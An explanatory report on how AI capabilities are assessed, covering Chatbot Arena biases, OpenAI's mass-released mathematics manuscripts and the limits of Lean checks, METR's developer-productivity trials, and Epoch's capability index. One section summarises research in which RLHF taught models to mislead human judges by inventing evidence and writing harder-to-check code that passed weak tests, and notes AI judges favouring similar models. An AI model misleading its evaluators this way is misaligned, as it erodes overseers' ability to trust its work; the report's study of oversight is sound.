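Karpathy called his polls a "LM Arena Lite", after Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess organisations do with game results. It avoids some weaknesses of his polls, because visitors supply a wide variety of prompts and the models write new answers each time. But the voters are still self-selected, and they may not be able to check whether an answer is correct.

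They also respond to style. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the site's researchers added the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the statistical model behind the ratings:

log-odds of preferring A = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

Here β is the effect of a style feature such as length. Longer answers tended to win, and the rankings of several models changed after adjusting for this. The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality, because layout can be part of what makes an answer good. For example, if a model has improved by giving shorter answers where they work better, adjusting for length may remove some of that improvement along with the bias.

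Selective reporting is a separate problem. Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing only the best of many results inflates a rating. If 27 variants are equally good and random error typically shifts each one's rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, which is over a third of the lead implied by a 57% preference.

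Singh and colleagues also found that the large companies received far more of the site's data than the developers of open models did, and that training on such data can substantially improve results on similar prompts. After his polls, Karpathy had said he thought AI companies had begun to fit their models to the leaderboard, partly by collecting the prompts people used there, and that its ratings were becoming less informative.

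Later comparisons of chat models also gave mixed results. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, an anonymous developer built a site where users could compare it with GPT-4o in several rounds of blind tests. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that users posted split results. The data-labelling company Surge AI had its evaluators rate the same two models on a seven-point scale and explain their ratings in writing, and they slightly preferred GPT-4o. Surge's analysis described GPT-4o as a sycophantic friend and GPT-5 as a polite professional. This description is more informative than the overall preference because it suggests what the raters were choosing between, and a person could like GPT-4o better but still get better work from GPT-5.

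### Has progress become invisible to the public?

GPT-4.5 became part of a dispute about what people can learn from their own impressions of AI. In January 2025, Garrison Lovely argued in a TIME essay, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, that models were improving mainly on difficult work that most users never give them. OpenAI's launch figures illustrate this. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the mathematics competition and o3-mini scored 87.3%, but someone who uses a chatbot for emails and recipes would have no chance to notice the difference. In April 2026, Karpathy and Jack Clark also wrote that most users do not see the gains. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if people believe this, but the claim could still be true.

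The computer scientist Cal Newport draws the opposite conclusion, treating the modest improvement that users feel as a sign that progress is slowing. One point in his favour is that people noticed earlier advances without special effort. The LessWrong commenter who found Karpathy's pairs so similar recalled that examples of GPT-3 and GPT-4 doing something new had spread quickly, and called the talk of taste "an accidental admission of defeat". If a company uses ten times as much computing power and its admirers have to explain why the result is better, the benefit of adding more may well be shrinking. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasters who took rapid progress seriously, also said after the launch that they now expected advanced AI somewhat later.

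In 2025, the researcher Jaime Sevilla pointed out that a tenfold increase in training compute had previously added about 10 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.5 gained nearly 20 over GPT-4o, and people were still unimpressed. Their disappointment therefore wasn't a reliable measure even of the progress that tests could detect.

Later results went against the broad claim that AI was slowing down. Scores in mathematics and programming kept rising quickly through 2025 and 2026, largely because of reasoning methods that GPT-4.5 lacked. Professional programmers noticed the improvement, though impressions can mislead them too, including about how much faster AI makes them. In June 2026, Willison quoted Karpathy saying of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap".

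A narrower version of Newport's argument has held up better. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the time that pretraining was no longer the best use of computing power, because o1, a reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. The public's lukewarm response was consistent with his judgement about pretraining, but it was a poor basis for predicting what other methods would achieve.

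None of this settled whether GPT-4.5 was a better writer. Altman said OpenAI had never received such passionate emails asking it to keep a model, which suggests that some users valued GPT-4.5 highly. But people who write such emails are self-selected, and users can become attached to a model because it flatters them. One initially sceptical reader reported preferring GPT-4.5 after studying examples collected by the writer Gwern. That reader may have learned to see a real difference or just learned what to admire, and only a blind test could distinguish the two.

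## OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts: judging work that few people can check

The people who voted on GPT-4.5's poems could at least read both poems. Research mathematics is harder to judge, because a proof may run to hundreds of pages and use ideas that only a handful of specialists know. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an AI model it had not released. The manuscripts contained claimed solutions to, or progress on, hundreds of open problems, and most people who wanted to know how good the model was could not check them.

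### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and a family can include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the model produced most results using one fixed procedure and, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

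One of the most striking claims concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis holds that they are all on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region along the strip's edge that narrows with height. The manuscript claims to exclude them from a band of width 1/8 along each edge.

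About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors. It had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of an earlier set of research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

### What mathematicians have found

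OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction in the other two, which depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, says experts found them. If the audit found them, the withdrawals provide little evidence of how well outside readers can spot such errors.

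The three withdrawals are a lower bound on the number of faulty manuscripts, since nobody had read most of the collection closely by then. The withdrawals also show how one mistake can spread. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof relies on two other new results from the release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the whole proof would have a 73% chance of being correct.

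Experts who looked at the manuscripts gave mixed reports. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the citations of other people's work were better in the papers he saw. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant, and that only one of those had a Lean proof.

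Poor writing can hide an error, because readers give up before they reach it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. His reaction is good evidence that the paper was badly written but weak evidence that the theorem is false.

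The zeta result has stronger support than most. Someone outside OpenAI has rechecked its Lean proof. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a trick in the statement. However, they wrote on 10 October that, for the formalised results as a group, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

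### What a Lean check establishes

A person or a model first writes the theorem in Lean, along with any necessary definitions that the library lacks. Either one then writes a proof in the same language. Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. A reader must also check that the proof adds no axioms and never uses the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a claim without proof.

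If the proof passes, it has no gaps and the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the checking software has a bug. This holds even for a proof too long for anyone to read. Such a check would have caught the sign error, because the steps after it would not have followed.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. They could write that for every number n there is such a pair larger than n. If they leave out "larger than n", the pair 3 and 5 works for every n, and Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of a trivial fact. The mistake is in the translation from English, and only someone who understands the original problem can notice it.

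On the Lean project's leaderboard for AI systems, software verifies the solutions automatically, while new problem statements go through careful review. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of conjectures written in Lean, ask contributors to report and fix incorrectly formalised statements.

A correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When the researchers asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who thought the successful check confirmed the original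 argument would have accepted a wrong proof of a true theorem.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, and published a paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives using derivatives of the input up to four orders higher. The closest result in the Lean code needs five orders, so it is weaker and has a different proof.

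Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians would learn from the paper, which still needs ordinary review.

Their article also argues that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of all mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. A specialist can still compare a particular nine-line statement with the theorem it is supposed to express.

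### Whether a result is new or important

People must also judge whether a proof is new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. A Lean check would have accepted those proofs, since they were correct. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it takes a different ability from finding a new proof.

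A result that is only partly new is harder to assess. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra and said that no one had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Human mathematicians also build on recent ideas, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the earlier papers will overestimate how much of the work the model did.

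*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses one of the August results. Its author, Henry Yuen, was unusually qualified to judge the result because he had proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016. He presumed that the new proof was correct, partly because OpenAI said it had a Lean formalisation, but he needed time to understand it. He could see that it started where his own paper had stopped and then used techniques from neighbouring fields to get past the limits of his approach. A month earlier, he had tried the problem on an older model, GPT-5.5, without much progress. This is some evidence that the newer system was more capable, although he made only one informal attempt and OpenAI may have used far more computing.

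### What the release supports about the model

Luck is a poor explanation for a long proof that passes a Lean check, even though a developer who reports only successes can make luck look like skill. A system with no mathematical ability would be very unlikely to produce such a proof, even if OpenAI made a thousand attempts at each problem. Each result with a correct formal statement and a new proof therefore gives a lower bound on what the model could do with the computing and assistance it had. The number of attempts matters much more for estimating how often the model would succeed.

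The model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000 problems if each family counts as one solved problem, or about 6% if only the claimed full solutions count. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% for an earlier set of problems. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because the newer problems may have been harder. The 9% could also be too low, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

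The average of three hours is similarly ambiguous because it covers only the published results, not the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems used three hours, the evaluation would have used about 32 hours for every family it produced. That is still little time for research mathematics, but it is roughly eleven times the stated average.

Without the list of failures, outsiders cannot tell what kinds of problems the model tends to fail on. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model didn't solve. Willison (2026) had raised the same issue in August, when OpenAI gave the cost of each of the ten successes but did not say how many other problems it had tried. Some of the October questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anybody at OpenAI, had come up with them. A model that chooses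 its own questions may favour those it can answer, and its success rate would then be a poor guide to how well it does on questions people give it.

It is also uncertain how much people helped the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, says that nearly all the results came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. If so, people had little opportunity to steer the model while it worked. But the prompt could contain a useful hint, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited its text for readability. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

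The formalised results are strong evidence that the model can do some original research mathematics. They are weaker evidence that it can do so reliably or without human help. Most of the results have not been formalised, and these add less evidence until specialists have read them.

Outsiders had even less evidence to assess later in October, when OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of the quantum field theories that physicists call Yang–Mills theories, which is part of another famous open problem. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists reviewed it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a panel of mathematicians set up to advise AI companies recommended against giving selected people early access, partly because a company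 can benefit from their reputations. Having five distinguished physicists review a proof makes the claim seem more credible even before any of them has endorsed it.

### When the test is wrong

Experts also make mistakes when they write the problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems for testing models. In June 2026 it released a revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Not every error makes the official answer wrong, but when one does, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

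Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer key is wrong on 10% of questions and that no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. A weak model that gets half the questions wrong will be marked wrong on 55% of questions, and the key will be wrong in about 18% of those cases. A strong model that gets only 5% wrong will be marked wrong on 14.5% of questions, and the key will be wrong in about 69% of those cases. Evaluators used to weak models will tend to blame the model when it disagrees with the key, which will usually be a mistake with a strong model.

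### Judging beyond one's own skill

Training can make a model's answers harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of the model's answers, including answers it gave before and after this training. The model's tasks were to answer questions about a long passage and to write computer programs. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people accepted wrong ones.

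RLHF made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18.3 for the programs. On the reading task, the trained model invented evidence or picked out details that supported a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that the judges wrote. If people reward convincing mistakes, training will produce more of them, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

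The models in that experiment were small by the standards of 2026, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But the same pressure applies whenever a developer trains a model on the approval of judges who miss some of its errors.

More recently, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether AI judges can fill the gap. They started with good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert a fault into each answer. In one example, the corrupted answer told the user to delete every account from a database instead of only the inactive ones. The same model and a smaller one then tried to repair the answers, with or without a hint about the fault. This produced pairs in which one repair had fixed the fault and the other had not.

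One model acted as both repairer and judge. Given a pair of answers from another model, it chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it could repair the fault without a hint, and 72.2% of the time when it needed a hint. The lower figure is still much better than chance, which is encouraging for oversight because a judge can sometimes recognise a good solution that it could not have produced unaided. Another AI judge decided which answers had fixed the fault. Human reviewers agreed closely with that judge on these artificial faults but much less on complaints from real conversations, so the results for those complaints are less reliable.

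Lee had a similar experience when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in OpenAI's manuscripts. It called the work "a serious hallucination". Without an independent check, it is hard to know whether the older model had found a real error or had failed to follow a correct argument.

Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by comparing how often they give the same answer with how often their accuracy alone would lead them to:

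similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is 0.71. (The published measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.)

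Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for how accurate those models were. They also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Shared mistakes make a second opinion much less useful. If three judges each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they miss it in the same cases.

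AI judges can still help reject poor work. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which AI systems made complete teaching videos for a particular kind of student. An AI judge scored 1,612 videos from 77 teams in the preliminary phase and selected the ten best systems. Fifty-nine people then compared pairs of videos from those ten. The judge had clearly separated out the weak entries, but it gave the strongest systems almost identical scores. Its ranking of the ten correlated at −0.17 with the human ranking.

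With only ten systems, that number is consistent with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one, so it doesn't establish that the judge preferred worse videos. The crowd's ranking was also imprecise, because it was based on just 246 comparisons. And because the judge had chosen the ten systems, it rated them similarly, which would weaken the correlation even if the judge were fairly good overall. The result does mean that we can't assume a judge can rank the best work just because it can filter out bad work.

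### How much approval is worth

A reviewer's approval is evidence that work is sound only to the extent that the reviewer would have rejected it if it were faulty. Suppose half of a set of manuscripts are sound and the reviewer approves all of those. The strength of the evidence from an approval then depends on how often the reviewer notices the faults in the other half.

| Chance of noticing a fault | Probability that an approved manuscript is sound |
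|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

A reviewer who never notices the faults adds no information, however experienced or sincere they are, and theorists have proved more general limits of this kind. The chance of noticing a fault also depends on what kind it is. Lean catches nearly every logical gap in a formal proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A specialist may recognise a borrowed idea at once but overlook a sign error deep in a long manuscript.

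Developers and regulators can measure this chance by planting errors, much as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did with chatbot answers. They could alter a step in some manuscripts and remove a condition from some formal statements, without telling the referees which ones, and count how many of the errors the referees catch. The planted errors should resemble those the model really makes, which may be subtler than anything a tester would think to insert. If the referees miss most of them, their approval of the remaining manuscripts is only weak evidence that those manuscripts are correct.

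## METR's developer studies: felt and measured speed

Programmers can usually check whether AI-written code works by running it. It is much harder for them to tell how much time the AI saved, because they can't do the same task for the first time both with and without it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, has run two experiments on this. In the first, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

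### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

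If developers chose when to use AI, they might choose it for tasks that would be quick anyway, which would make the AI look better than it is. Because a coin toss decided instead, the two groups of tasks differed only by chance. The developers also had to define each task before the toss, so they couldn't appear more productive with AI by splitting one job into three.

The trial measured the change in working time:

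change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. A job that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 48. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

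### Why the developers misjudged their speed

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But while developers find out that they underestimated a task by doing it, they can't find out the same way that they overestimated the AI's help, because they don't also do the same task without AI.

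The developers may also have felt faster because working with AI was easier. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said that working this way took less effort. If people judge their speed partly by how hard they worked, easier work may seem faster. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and rated the evidence for one of them, trading speed for ease, as unclear. They found better evidence for five others, including the AI's unreliability (the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left less for the AI to contribute.

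The 19% slowdown is only weak evidence about what the models could do, because it reflects the developers' choices as well as the models' abilities. The developers were free to ignore the AI, and anyone who cared only about speed and knew exactly when AI would help would not be slower on average for having the option. In preliminary tests, agents (AI programs that carry out a task over many steps) running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from some of the same projects. They typically left out documentation or important tests, which a person would have had to add before the project accepted the code.

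It is also uncertain how far the result applies to other developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data to allow for differences between this trial and others like it. A single trial can't show how large those differences are, so the paper tries several assumptions, most of them based on collections of medical and economic trials. Depending on the assumption, it estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average. This is much less certain than the original interval suggests, even for the AI tools of early 2025.

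### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, and published the results in February 2026. The data covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
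| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time, but METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is confusing because a negative speedup sounds like a slowdown. The estimate for the original developers moved from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes it as essentially unchanged, which would be correct if they had been 18% slower. Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, and METR calls the data unreliable. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the -18% estimate as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

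### The tasks that developers withheld

METR is mainly concerned about which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate how much time AI saves.

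Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the other 50, so the true average saving is 25%. The developer withholds 20 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up. The experiment then includes 30 tasks on which AI saves half the time and 50 on which it saves nothing, so the average saving is about 19%. The coin toss can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that the developer submits.

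The same problem can hide progress. Suppose a better model saves 80% of the time on the first 50 tasks, which raises the true average saving from 25% to 40%. The developer now dislikes working without AI so much that they withhold 40 of those tasks. The experiment then includes only 10 tasks with a saving and 50 without, so the measured average saving falls from 19% to 13%.

This argument assumes that developers know roughly which tasks AI will speed up. Developers in the first trial were wrong about AI's average effect, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If the withheld tasks were no better suited to AI than the rest, the experiment in the example would still measure a saving of 25%. But people can overestimate how much AI helps and still know where it helps most, so METR is probably right that its figures understate the saving. The size of the understatement is hard to estimate,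 because the 30% to 50% is a share of developers and METR doesn't report what share of tasks they withheld.

Other, less serious problems also make the results harder to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR is considering several new designs, each with its own weakness. If the coin toss assigned each developer to use AI for every task or for none, nobody would have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but people who rely on AI would be even less willing to join. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't select them, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work.

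### Speed and value

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI than without it. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

These answers can both be accurate, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of an academic who starts spending a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so the academic can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website isn't very useful, the week's work is worth little more than it was before.

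In an earlier note on the same problem, METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time each pull request takes, and the engineer still divides the day equally, producing four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to measure the gain.

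| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 8 hours of work now takes 6 | 33% |
| Value of the day's work | √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4), if value is √(documents × pull requests) | 41% |
| Speed on the new tasks | 12 hours of work now takes 8 | 50% |

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive this order from a model in which people divide their time to produce the most value. The gap widens as AI's advantage becomes more uneven. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the three gains are 67%, 124% and 200%. The order can fail to hold when people misjudge where AI helps them, as the developers in the first trial may have done.

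The survey also has the weakness that the first trial exposed, because it relies on people's beliefs about how their work would have gone without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have given it too much weight. Their work may also offer fewer opportunities to benefit from AI. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

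Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative, since many respondents came from METR's own networks and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Even an accurate estimate of value would be weak evidence of a model's programming ability. A model could write better code than the respondent and still add little value if writing code was a small part of the job.

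### What output records add

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change. By these estimates, on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025, the contributors produced work that would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. A year later, they did so on 8% of their working days.

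Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so this suggests that AI contributed substantially. But it is only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. The AI judges also disagreed, and for a typical change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. AI companies' reports about their own staff have similar problems, and Kwa (2026) notes that some of the extra code may be long-winded or barely useful.

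He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Other changes at the company could have contributed to the increase. He and his colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the estimate may still partly reflect other differences between them.

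The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers probably did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Acceptance was therefore weaker evidence that the code was sound, although developers did not later have to reverse a larger share of pull requests.

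The growth in the company's output shows that AI probably helped, but not how much each new model improved on the last. Anthropic released three models during the study. He and colleagues tested whether these releases explained the growth by adding an imaginary one in August 2025, when no new model came out. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Use of AI was rising throughout the company, so almost any date would have looked like a turning point.

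In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when AI use was less common. Newer kinds of tools increased the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by more. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised it by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%.

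The increase shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing software.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at these later stages, so extra code soon has to wait for a person.

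This makes the number of releases a poor measure of programming ability. Suppose coding takes a quarter of the time needed for a release, and AI does it instantly. Each release then takes three quarters of the original time, so a team can produce 33% more releases. The team gets the same increase if coding takes half the time and AI only doubles its speed. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs to know how the team divided its time before it had AI.

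Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may be taking time to find users, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

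## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one score estimated from many benchmarks

A programmer's working time depends on many things besides how good the AI is. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, test the model more directly. But no single benchmark can show progress over a long period, because weak models score close to zero on a hard one and strong models score close to 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore draws on 41 benchmarks to give each model a single score.

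The score estimates a latent variable, an unmeasured quantity that researchers infer from several measurements they expect it to influence. The best-known example is intelligence, which IQ tests estimate. With the ECI, researchers observe each model's benchmark results and infer a level of general capability that helps explain them.

### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method that educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. They assume that the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

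score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This is the same logistic curve as in Elo's chess formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, the formula gives these scores:

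| Capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 27% |
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 95% |

Slower gains near the top of a single benchmark are not evidence that AI progress has slowed. Similarly, if a chess engine keeps playing the same opponent, its win rate rises more slowly as it nears 100%, even if the engine is improving as fast as before.

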